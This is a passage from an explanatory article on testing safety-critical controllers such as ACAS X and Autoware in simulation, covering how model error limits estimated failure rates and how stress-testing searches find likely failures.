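| Autoware version number | not given | not given |

Autoware seems to have gone from about 2,000 times worse than a human driver to 1,000 times worse, but its own crash rate fell by only 28%. More than half of the improvement in the ratio came from a 61% rise in the human benchmark.

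Neither paper explains the changes. Both tests bypassed the sensors and used the same type of cloud computer. The identical computing time could mean that the team reanalysed the earlier runs and excluded some of them, or that it carried one figure over from the earlier paper. A newer version of Autoware could also have lowered the crash rate. If the team recalibrated the traffic to match the higher benchmark, the simulated drivers would have made more mistakes, which by itself should have raised Autoware's crash rate.

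The fall may also be due to chance. If each estimate has a relative error of 20%, the difference is 1.1 standard errors. If the relative error is 10%, the difference is 2.2 standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence of a real change. The papers give no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell from them whether Autoware improved.

### What each assessment can support

EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa for European operations and monitoring it in service. It also recommended that training material warn pilots about very close encounters without a resolution advisory and about late traffic advisories. A regulator has good grounds to expect far fewer alerts, since both the recordings and the model show the reduction. ACAS Xa also greatly lowers the risk when one pilot ignores advisories, which is a strong argument for the change because some pilots do ignore them.

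The 16–24% reduction in NMACs is less certain. It depends on how often equipped aircraft meet unequipped ones, so an airline that almost never meets unequipped traffic would get little of that benefit. The study does not show that ACAS Xa is safer at every altitude, and there is evidence that it is not safer at 5,000–13,500 ft. A regulator also cannot get a collision rate per flight hour from the risk ratios.

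The main conclusion about Autoware would hold despite a large error in the traffic model. If the simulated drivers made mistakes ten times too often and every crash followed from such a mistake, the corrected crash rate would still be about 100 times the human benchmark. The perfect sensor data also probably made Autoware look safer than it would be on a real road. A city would therefore have good reason to refuse driverless operation of the tested version, but it could not use the figure of 1,000 as a forecast for its own streets or apply it to another company's software.

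Developers can use some of the findings without trusting the crash rate. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its path around a car that had edged in. The Autoware team fixed this fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light because it predicted that a crossing car would run a red light. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already documented in the Autoware manual.

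## How far the rate can be trusted when the model is wrong

The estimates for ACAS Xa and Autoware both describe simulated traffic. The difference between such an estimate and the real failure rate has two parts:

estimate − real rate = (estimate − rate in the model) + (rate in the model − real rate)

Adding runs reduces the sampling error in the estimated rate but does not change the model error.

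Take the earlier example of a controller that fails in 5% of encounters with a rare manoeuvre and almost never otherwise. The model gives the manoeuvre a probability of 0.001, but suppose that real pilots make it in 0.003 of encounters. The real failure rate is then three times the rate in the model. With the equal sampling described earlier, the analyst would report the following, in units of 10⁻⁵:

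| Runs | 95% interval for the failure rate | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 4.0–6.0 | 15 |
| 1.2 million | 4.9–5.1 | 15 |
| 120 million | 5.00–5.02 | 15 |

More runs make the result look more certain but bring it no closer to the real rate.

The choice of traffic model can determine whether testing finds any failures at all. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports tests of a simple driving controller over a distance of 400 m. The controller had no accidents in SUMO, where simulated drivers follow rules designed to avoid them. In traffic based on recorded driving, it had 276 accidents, a rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per test. The sampling error of that rate is only about 6%, but the rate could be off by much more if the traffic model is wrong.

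### How much a small mismatch can matter

A standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions is the total variation distance. If *P* is the real distribution of encounters and *P*₀ the nominal one, it is

δ = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *P*₀(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible encounters. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no encounters in common. It is also the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between them. Failure of the controller is one such event, so

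|real failure rate − failure rate in the model| ≤ δ

Turning one distribution into the other requires moving a total probability of δ from some encounters to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from safe encounters to encounters in which the controller fails.

A distance of 0.001 is a very close fit by ordinary standards. Someone guessing whether a single encounter was real or simulated, with even odds beforehand, would be right at most 50.05% of the time. But if the failure rate in the model is 5 × 10⁻⁵, the bound allows a real rate of up to 1.05 × 10⁻³, or 21 times as high. Errors can also add up in a model that generates behaviour second by second, so an error of 0.00002 in each of 50 steps can produce a distance of 0.001.

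A real rate more than twice the estimate can be ruled out only if the distance is below 5 × 10⁻⁵. Recorded data cannot establish such a close fit. Suppose an analyst sorts the 411,867 encounters behind the American model into just 100 equally common types and compares the counts with those a perfect model predicts. Chance alone would produce an apparent distance of about 0.006, more than a hundred times the limit.

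The bound is a worst case, and real mismatches are often much less harmful. The American and European encounter models differ by far more than 0.001 in the share of aircraft in level flight, yet they give nearly the same probability of an NMAC without TCAS. Overall fit, good or bad, is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the failure rate. That accuracy depends on how well the model fits in the few encounters where the controller fails.

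### Behaviour missing from the recordings

The model may give a behaviour too little probability because nobody has recorded it. The 3/*n* bound for runs without a failure also applies to recordings. At 95% confidence, a behaviour absent from 100,000 independent recordings may occur in up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. If the controller failed every time, the behaviour would add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate, which is 60% of an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and thirty times an estimate of 10⁻⁶. For the roughly 23,500 encounters behind the safety version of the European model, the corresponding limit is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

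This limit applies to one behaviour that the analyst names in advance. There may be many unrecorded behaviours, each very rare but together fairly common. The Good–Turing method estimates their combined probability as the number of encounter types that occur exactly once, divided by the total number of recorded encounters. If 200 types occur once each in 100,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 0.002. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides encounters into types, but it is a useful warning that new behaviour is still appearing in the recordings.

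### Comparing the model with other tracks

The most direct way to check a model is to compare it with tracks that its developers did not use for fitting, or with tracks from another source. Griffith, Edwards and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried the second approach in *Due Regard Encounter Model Version 1.0* (2013). Their model is for testing drones that fly over the ocean without air traffic control. Radar does not reach most of that airspace, so they used a traffic-management data feed that updates each aircraft's position only once a minute.

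To test whether such sparse data were good enough, the researchers selected flights near a long-range radar in Nova Scotia that both the radar and the feed had recorded. They fitted one model to each source, using 1,775 hours of flight data for each. They then compared the models' networks using a similarity score, which is positive if two networks are probably the same and negative if they are probably different. The score was negative both for the networks for the initial situation (−186,441) and for the networks for changes from one second to the next (−564).

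The two networks in each pair therefore differed by this measure. However, their distributions of airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate looked very similar on graphs, and Griffith and colleagues assumed that the models were similar enough to evaluate a collision-avoidance system.

They may be right, because scores of this kind generally grow with the amount of data, so a small difference can produce a large negative value. But the graphs show only one variable at a time, and two models can match on every graph but differ on combinations of variables, such as how often aircraft turn while descending. A manoeuvre that begins and ends between two reports can also be missing from the feed. A better test would have been to run the same controller against both models and compare the NMAC probabilities.

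Griffith and colleagues also checked whether simulated airspeeds drift away from the recorded ones during a long simulation. They used a chi-squared test, which is based on

χ² = *N* · Σ (simulated share − recorded share)² / recorded share

where *N* is the sample size and the sum runs over the airspeed bins. After 1,000 seconds the *p*-value was 0.913, far above their threshold of 0.01 for rejecting the model.

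With a very large sample, this test rejects almost any model because even trivial differences become statistically significant. Griffith and colleagues therefore replaced *N* with the number of bins raised to the power 2.5, which gives an effective sample size of 56 for their five airspeed bins. With the same difference, the model would have failed at a sample size of about 800. At 56, the model would still pass if a speed range that contains one in 1,000 recorded aircraft were fifteen times too common in the simulation, or missing from it. The test can detect a large drift in speed but has almost no power to detect errors in rare behaviour.

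Simulated drivers that perfectly match new recordings may still react to the controller under test differently from real drivers. Rahmani and colleagues list the need for realistic reactions, "counterfactual validity under intervention", among the issues that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address.

### Comparing outcomes in real encounters

Another option is to reconstruct real encounters and check whether the simulation produces the same outcome. Netjasov, Vidosavljevic and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Validation of a Mathematical Model of ACAS Operations*, did this for seven encounters, using a model of TCAS, the pilots and the air traffic controllers.

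| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did TCAS activate, as in reality? | Yes in 7 of 7 |
| Did it issue the same type of alert? | Yes in 6 of 7 |
| Did it choose the same directions? | Yes in 5 of 6 |
| How much did vertical separation differ? | From 773 ft less to 345 ft more |

With only seven encounters, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 35% (at 95% confidence) even if all seven matched.

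In the encounter with the wrong directions, Netjasov and colleagues assumed that one aircraft was descending at 1,275 ft per minute. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, varying this rate by up to 10% either way, and the directions matched reality in 129 runs. The advisory reversed at about 1,185 ft per minute, 7% below the assumed rate, so a small error in one input can change the advisory completely.

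In the encounter where the simulated alert was of the wrong type, EUROCONTROL's own simulator also issued only a traffic advisory, whereas the real system had issued a resolution advisory. The real alert may have been unnecessary, as Netjasov and colleagues suggest. But the simulators' agreement is weak evidence for this, because both used the same reconstruction, in which each aircraft kept a constant speed and heading.

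### From uncertain probabilities to an uncertain rate

Analysts can also calculate how much uncertainty the limited recordings add to the failure rate. Each probability in a Bayesian network comes from counts in the recordings, and those counts also determine a range of plausible values for it. Analysts draw a complete set of probabilities from these ranges, calculate the failure rate, and repeat the process several hundred times. The spread of the resulting rates measures the uncertainty.

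Suppose the probability of 0.001 for the rare manoeuvre is based on 20 occurrences in 20,000 recorded encounters. With the same prior as in the encounter model, the 95% range for its real frequency is 0.00065 to 0.0015. The corresponding range for the failure rate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, and more simulation would not narrow it. If the probability is based on only 2 occurrences in 2,000 encounters, the range for the failure rate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which includes the real rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ from the opening example.

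The analyst can reuse the existing simulation runs for each new set of probabilities by multiplying each run's result by a weight, which is the run's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, as in importance sampling. Griffith and colleagues describe this method for trying a different distribution of horizontal miss distances. They use similar weights to correct a known mismatch in their own model, which draws aircraft speeds from the whole population even though fast aircraft encounter others more often. However, reweighting cannot account for behaviour that never occurred in the runs.

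The calculation also assumes that the structure of the network is correct. In the earlier example with 1,000 aircraft, leaving out one arrow raised the probability of a turn from 4.5% to 24%. Analysts therefore need to vary the structure and other assumptions, including those about sensor errors and pilot behaviour, which Stroeve says validation studies have considered only to a limited extent. Varying one assumption at a time can miss important combinations. If the rare manoeuvre is three times as common as assumed and the controller fails in it twice as often, the failure rate is six times as high.

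### A second model and the worst case

Using a second model, fitted by another team to different data, changes many assumptions at once. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which TCAS reduced collision risk about 8-fold (a risk ratio of 0.125) with one equipped aircraft and about 62-fold (0.016) when both were equipped and the pilots responded. EUROCONTROL's simulations with the European model gave ratios of about 0.12 and less than 0.002.

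The figures agree closely when one aircraft is equipped, which is encouraging, but differ by a factor of at least eight when two are. The encounter models may not be the only reason for that difference, since the analyses may also have treated sensors and pilots differently. The current American and European encounter models also share a basic design, so comparing them could miss an error in that design.

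The Michigan team could make a similar comparison. In the 2025 version of their study, Liu and colleagues use two sets of parameters for the simulated drivers, one based on Waymo's recordings and the other on a study of 100 instrumented cars. Calculating Autoware's crash rate separately with each set would show how much the rate depends on the choice of parameters.

An analyst can go further and report the highest failure rate over a whole set of plausible models. The result depends heavily on the choice of set. For a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the original model:

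| Assumption about real traffic | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|
| The total variation distance from the model is at most 0.001 | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| No encounter is more than three times as likely as in the model | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Only the frequency of the rare manoeuvre is wrong, and it is at most 0.002 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The assumption in the second row cannot hold if real traffic includes encounters that are impossible in the model, because three times zero is still zero. The analyst can allow for such encounters separately. If they have a total probability of at most ε, and every other encounter is at most *c* times as likely as in the model, then

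real failure rate ≤ *c* · (failure rate in the model) + ε

With *c* = 3 and ε = 3 × 10⁻⁵, the limit is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The data may not support any particular value of *c* or ε, and an analyst who chooses values that are too small will be overconfident that the controller is safe.

### Why matching the crash records is not an independent test

The close match between Liu and colleagues' simulated human crash rate and the Michigan records mainly shows that their calibration worked. They present the match as confirming the simulation's fidelity, but according to the 2025 version, the crash data they used for calibration came from Michigan in 2016–2021, the same state and years as the benchmark. The calibration covered the crash rate as well as the types and locations of crashes.

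A simulation can match the real crash rate and still contain large errors that offset each other. Suppose real drivers make a dangerous mistake 3 times in 10,000 miles, and other drivers fail to prevent a crash after 1% of these mistakes. In the simulation, mistakes are ten times as frequent, but other drivers fail to prevent a crash after only 0.1% of them. Both have 3 crashes per million miles. A controller that fails to prevent a crash after 2% of other drivers' mistakes would have 6 such crashes per million miles on real roads, twice the human rate, but 60 in the simulation, twenty times the human rate.

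An independent test would check the model against something it was not adjusted to match. For example, Liu and colleagues could sort the simulated human drivers' crashes by the difference in speed at impact, as they already do for Autoware's, and compare the results with real crashes. They could also calibrate the model on one city's records and try to predict another's. They say that reproducing human driving accurately over long periods remains a significant challenge.

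### Tuning and testing on the same model

Model error becomes more serious when developers use the model to improve the controller. Consider two versions of a controller and two rare manoeuvres, with invented figures:

| | Frequency in the model | Real frequency | Version A fails | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 5% | 1% |
| Manoeuvre 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 5% | 15% |
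| Failure rate in the model | | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Real failure rate | | | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The model understates the failure rate of version B much more than that of version A, so developers who rely on it will choose version B, although version A is safer. Tuning tends to favour versions that do badly in situations the model makes too rare, because failures there count for little in the tuning. Testing the chosen version on new encounters from the same model would not reveal the problem.

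Developers of the logic behind ACAS X recognised early the related risk that the probabilistic model used to compute the logic may not adequately represent the real world (*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors*, 2010). In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) addressed this with two encounter models, a white-noise model in which aircraft accelerate at random and a correlated model based on radar tracks.

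They first kept the logic fixed and changed the parameters of the simulated environment, which shows how a finished controller performs in traffic that its designers did not expect. They then kept the environment fixed and changed the parameters used to compute the logic, which shows how accurately the designers need to know those parameters. They also varied the structure of the model.

Designers can also build a worst case into the logic itself. Ordinary dynamic programming scores an advisory by averaging over possible next states. Robust dynamic programming does this for every transition model in a chosen set and uses the lowest score:

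*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + min over *T* of Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested a robust version of their logic on both encounter models. However, they note that systems that guard against any possible manoeuvre by the other aircraft can alert far too often.

The optimised logic had a lower collision probability and fewer alerts than TCAS over millions of encounters drawn from a detailed encounter model. This is better evidence than a test on the simplified model used for the optimisation. But the test becomes less independent of the design once developers adjust the logic in response to the results.

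The 15-month tuning of ACAS X worked this way. Holland and colleagues estimated the risk ratio on the American encounter model throughout. The final version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS on the same encounters, a reduction of 59%.

Tuning to the model seems to explain only part of this advantage. Even the first version was substantially safer than TCAS. The developers adjusted a limited number of penalties rather than every entry in the table, and much of the work aimed to reduce unwanted alerts, which they measured mainly on recordings. They also checked the system against a European encounter model, although Holland and colleagues do not give the results.

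EUROCONTROL's later study found a smaller advantage of 16–24% on its own encounter model. Some of the drop from 59% could reflect tuning to the American model, but the two figures don't isolate that effect because the later study also tested a different version of ACAS Xa, in different traffic and with different assumptions about sensors.

### When a risk ratio is more reliable than a rate

The common defence of these simulations, that errors in the encounter model largely cancel in the risk ratio, holds for errors that affect all encounters equally but not, as noted earlier, for errors in the mix of encounters. How much the mix matters depends on which encounters the model gets wrong. Suppose that without the system there are 1,000 NMACs, 950 in ordinary encounters and 50 in awkward ones. The controller reduces the 950 to 38 but the 50 only to 25.

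| Real traffic compared with the model | NMACs without the system | NMACs with the system | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 | 63 | 0.063 |
| All encounters three times as common | 3,000 | 189 | 0.063 |
| Only ordinary encounters three times as common | 2,900 | 139 | 0.048 |
| Only awkward encounters three times as common | 1,100 | 113 | 0.103 |

An error in the ordinary encounters mostly cancels out of the ratio. Here the number of NMACs with the system more than doubles, while the ratio falls by 24%. But if awkward encounters are too rare in the model, the ratio is almost as wrong as the rate. The real number of NMACs with the system is then 79% higher than in the model, and the real ratio is 63% higher.

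Errors in the frequency of induced NMACs do not cancel at all in the risk ratio, because those encounters would have been safe without the system and add nothing to the denominator. In Holland and colleagues' results, induced NMACs account for 0.81 percentage points of ACAS X's 1.48% risk ratio. If the encounters that cause them were three times as common in reality, the ratio would rise to about 3.1%. If TCAS's induced NMACs occur in other encounters, its risk ratio would stay at 3.6%, and most of ACAS X's advantage would disappear. If they occur in the same encounters, TCAS's ratio would rise to about 6.8%, and ACAS X would keep its lead.

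Comparing a driverless car with simulated human drivers in the same traffic offers even less protection against model error when the simulated drivers are calibrated as Liu and colleagues do. Calibration keeps the human crash rate close to the real figure even if the simulated drivers make the wrong mix of mistakes. The controller's crash rate isn't tied to a real figure in this way, so an error in that mix can directly distort the ratio of the two rates.

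## Searching for likely failures

To fix a controller, engineers need to know which sequences of events end in failure and which of them is most likely in normal operation. A failure rate does not contain this information. A search for the most likely failure only has to find one sequence, not all the failures in the right proportions.

### From any failure to the most likely one

*Falsification* means searching for inputs that make a system break a safety rule. The program simulates a run, measures how close the system came to breaking the rule, changes the inputs and tries again. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), falsification methods usually look for the most severe failure, however improbable. For a car, that can produce useless examples, because an oncoming driver can always swerve across the line too late for any controller to avoid the crash.

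Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure under the nominal distribution. It treats the search as a Markov decision process, like the one used to compute the ACAS X table, but in AST the decisions determine what happens around the controller.

- The *state* is everything in the simulator, including the positions of the aircraft, the controller's memory and any advisory to which a pilot has not yet responded.
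- The *disturbances* are the random quantities that the search may choose at each step, such as the counterpart's next vertical speed or an error in a sensor reading. The nominal distribution gives each disturbance *x* a probability *p*(*x* | *s*) in state *s*.
- The *reward* is log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every step. At the end, the search gets a bonus *R* if the run failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance *d* if it did not.

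Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs, the most likely one has the highest total. The penalty also ranks the safe runs, which guides the search before it finds a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that *R* is generally zero.

Suppose a counterpart makes three moves in a row. On each move, it stays level with probability 0.95, descends gently with probability 0.049, or descends steeply with probability 0.001. The outcomes below are invented.

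| Moves | Outcome | Sum of log-probabilities | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, level, level | Misses by 600 ft | −0.15 | −600 | −600.15 |
| Gentle, level, level | Misses by 300 ft | −3.12 | −300 | −303.12 |
| Level, level, steep | NMAC | −7.01 | 0 | −7.01 |
| Gentle, gentle, level | NMAC | −6.08 | 0 | −6.08 |

The two gentle descents win. Their probability is 0.0023, about 2.5 times that of the path with one steep descent.

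The search result depends on the penalty's units and on how distance is measured. With distances in nautical miles, the first row would score −0.25, and the search would return a harmless encounter. Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance at the closest point, which ranks a pass 150 ft directly overhead as closer to failure than a pass 510 ft to the side at the aircraft's own altitude. The second pass is 10 ft from being an NMAC. The margin max(*d*/5, *h*) described earlier would rank them correctly, scoring the overhead pass 150 and the side pass 102.

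### Searching with random seeds

The FAA gave Lee and colleagues a prototype of ACAS X as compiled software, so they could not read or restore its internal state. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random number generator. A *seed* is a number that fixes the generator's output, so the same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter. The program returns to an earlier moment by restarting the encounter and replaying the seeds up to that point.

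The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences. At each point it either draws a new seed or reuses the known seed with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the average total reward after choosing that seed, *N* is the number of visits to that point in the encounter, *n* is the number of times the program has chosen the seed there, and *c* sets how much to favour seeds it has rarely tried. When the program reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages.

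Other algorithms can maximise the same reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than tree search, and more efficiently.

### Failures found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations from the American correlated encounter model, each with two aircraft equipped with ACAS X. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and had every pilot comply with advisories after a fixed delay. With 2,000 simulated runs per starting situation, the search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. In a separate comparison on a laptop, plain Monte Carlo simulation found no near mid-air collisions in the same computing time as the search.

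The 18% is not a failure probability, because the search selected the pilots' moves. Its value lies in the kinds of failure it revealed:

- *Crossing during the pilot's delay.* The two aircraft crossed in altitude after one pilot received an advisory to climb but before the climb began. That aircraft then climbed from below towards the other one, and a later reversal came too late.
- *Fast turns combined with fast descents.* In one example, an aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended rapidly. The turn shortened the time to closest approach, which ACAS X has to estimate from range, bearing and altitude.
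- *Manoeuvres against the advisory.* The pilot flew the wrong way during the response delay and only then complied. ACAS X resolved most such encounters unless the manoeuvre was very aggressive.
- *Sudden vertical manoeuvres.* Two level aircraft were about to pass safely when one accelerated towards the other's altitude.

Most of the near mid-air collisions had several causes. In the plotted example of a crossing during the delay, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and one had changed its vertical speed twice before the advisory.

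A second set of 100 searches used three aircraft, evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre. It produced 25 NMACs, some of which exposed a weakness in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair of systems agrees on which aircraft climbs and which descends. Normally, an aircraft that gets conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they pass above and below it. In these encounters, all three aircraft got conflicting messages, so all three received the same vertical instruction and gained no separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it.

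### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran both on the same seeds and changed the reward to favor encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS kept the aircraft far apart. The bonus for a failure has to be large. Without it, an encounter in which the aircraft pass 600 ft apart under ACAS X and 1,500 ft apart under TCAS would score +900 before the log-probabilities are added, while one in which ACAS X fails and the aircraft pass 400 ft apart under TCAS would score only +400.

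They searched 2,700 starting situations in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each:

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Paths ending in an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting situations they came from | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the search produced 39% more failures of TCAS. Counting starting situations is better, because ten paths from one start may be nearly the same encounter. If each of the 32 starting situations were equally likely to favour either system, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5% of the time. Both counts depend partly on how easily the search finds each kind of failure, so they are weaker evidence of relative safety than a risk ratio.

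In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other's altitude at more than 4,200 ft per minute, and ACAS X told both to level off. They could not do so in time and crossed in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its advisories in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back together. When TCAS was used in the same encounter, it gave no resolution advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In other cases, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. Lee and colleagues describe late alerting in ACAS X as a trade-off, since it avoids many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when vertical speeds are high.

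In several failures, TCAS reversed its advisories. In one, it issued the first advisories just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilots' responses brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted, and a third crossing ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept to its first advisories.

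### Sampling the whole range of failures

The most likely path can belong to a less common type of failure. Suppose the controller in the three-move example also fails if the steep descent comes first or second. Each of the three steep-descent paths has a probability of 0.0009, so their total is 0.0027, which is more than the gentle path's 0.0023. An engineer who fixed only the most likely path would leave more than half of this risk in place.

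Other methods therefore sample from the *distribution over failures*, the nominal distribution restricted to runs that fail. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, use the gradient of the simulation to move from one sampled run to the next. For a run that misses failure by a distance Δ, they replace the strict condition with a score of

log *p*(*x*) − Δ²/(2ε)

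plus a constant, where ε is between 0.01 and 0.1 in their tests. The ingredients resemble those of AST, but the method draws many runs in proportion to this score instead of looking for the maximum. Several chains of samples start from different places so that they do not all settle on one type of failure.

In one test, a car approached a pedestrian at a crossing. About 78% of the runs sampled by the method ended in a collision, compared with 0.05% in plain simulation. The method found collisions caused by sensor errors and others in which the pedestrian changed course, while the two comparison methods found only those caused by sensor errors. The method needs a simulator whose gradients can be computed, so it cannot be used on controllers supplied as compiled software.

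*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) avoids that requirement with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Here the data are sequences of disturbances, and the network also takes a requested margin from failure as input.

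1. Draw disturbance sequences from the nominal distribution, simulate them and record each margin.
2. Train the network to generate sequences with a requested margin.
3. Request margins between the current threshold and failure, simulate the results and record the true margins.
4. Lower the threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs, 30% or 50%, falls below it. Retrain on the more dangerous sequences collected so far, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

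The five test problems were a two-dimensional example, a pendulum, a car at an intersection, a lunar lander and the system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. The F-16 starts at 600 ft with its nose 30 degrees down, and the disturbances are 1,200 errors in its measured orientation and rotation. For comparison, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 true failures of each system by plain simulation. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so collecting its failures took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

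In the table, coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated one nearby.

| Problem | Method | Coverage | Generated runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion | 88% | 67% |
| | AST | 3% | 91% |
| | Cross-entropy | none | 0% |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 98% | 69% |
| | AST | 0.2% | 41% |
| | Cross-entropy | 34% | 42% |

On the lander, AST caused a failure in 91% of its runs, but it was nearly always the same failure. This is reasonable for a method designed to find the most likely failure, but of little use to an engineer who wants a list of everything that can go wrong.

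High coverage does not guarantee that the types of failure appear in the right proportions. Training does not weight sequences by their nominal probability, so an error in the proportions could persist from one round to the next. Delecki and colleagues could check their results against ground truth only because plain simulation was barely feasible.

### Measuring where behaviour changes

A collection of failures also doesn't show how close the safe cases were to failing. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) changes one measured quantity in small steps and records where the controller's behaviour changes. One series tests 12 widths of a corridor left by two parked cars, from 3.64 m down to zero, with three runs at each width. The car under test is 1.84 m wide, and corridors narrower than 2.30 m count as blocked.

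For each width they estimate *commitment*, the probability that the car attempts the passage, and *competence*, the probability that it passes without contact. Where the results are mixed, they fit a curve of the form

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*x* − *x*\*)))

where *x* is the width and β sets how steep the curve is. The boundary *x*\* is the width at which the probability is one half.

| Driving software | Commits from | Passes cleanly from | Stopped when blocked |
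|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | every width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 |
| SimLingo | every width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 |

All but the first are learned systems. HiP-AD can pass through narrower gaps than TFv6, but it also attempts some that are too narrow for it. BridgeDrive and SimLingo drive into the parked cars even when the corridor is closed.

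Developers can repeat the measurement after each change to the software. Bulat and colleagues did this for a warehouse robot. In one series of tests, the robot drove at seven passable gaps and three blocked ones, five times each. At first it passed cleanly in 11 of the 35 runs at passable gaps and stopped in all 15 runs at blocked ones. After further training of the whole network, it passed cleanly in all 35 runs at passable gaps but did not stop in any of the 15 runs at blocked ones.

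These curves do not depend on how often narrow corridors occur in traffic, so an error in the nominal distribution cannot distort them. Calculating a crash rate would require those frequencies and many more runs, since three runs without contact are compatible with a contact probability as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). The result also applies only to the quantity that varied. When Bulat and colleagues placed 14 different objects equally far into the lane, TFv6 did not pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed the other twelve every time.

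### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft searches. They note that in each of these cases, either no NMAC was reachable from that start or the search missed it. Searches kept finding more NMACs with more computing time, so the 18 starts where a search found one are best read as a minimum.

The 3/*n* bound for failure-free runs does not apply here, because the runs are not independent draws from the nominal distribution. The search can also miss rare moves, because each new seed produces a disturbance drawn from the nominal distribution, and 2,000 runs of at most 50 steps allow at most 100,000 draws. A dangerous move with a probability of one in a million per step would have less than a 10% chance of being drawn at all.

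Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but only for a mathematical model of the system, which developers often have to simplify. A search that finds no failures is more informative if engineers have first run it on a version of the controller with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, finding no failures in the new version is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### Errors in the nominal distribution

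A search ranks failures by their probability in the model, so errors in those probabilities carry over to the ranking. Corso and colleagues had no driving data for their T-junction test and chose the probabilities by hand. They let each driver switch the turn signal on or off by mistake with a probability of 0.001 every 0.18 seconds, or about once every three minutes. One of the collisions they found depends on this mistake, because the car under test pulls out in front of a car that signals a turn but drives straight on. If real drivers make the mistake once an hour, the model makes it twenty times too common.

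The ACAS X searches overestimated the likelihood of some failures and could not find others. Traffic advisories usually make pilots aware of nearby aircraft before a resolution advisory, but the simulator did not model this. Lee and colleagues therefore consider sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft even rarer than the model predicts. Every simulated pilot also eventually complied with the resolution advisory, so the search could never find an accident like Überlingen.

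The score also leaves out the probability of the starting situation, which stays fixed during each search. In one of the ACAS X failures, the aircraft started out flying apart but turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether real aircraft would ever get into that position.

### Judging whether a failure is plausible

An engineer first has to rule out a fault in the simulator. In one of Bulat and colleagues' scenarios, a vending machine tipped over before any car arrived, and in another the oncoming cars collided with each other. The researchers excluded both scenarios from the scores.

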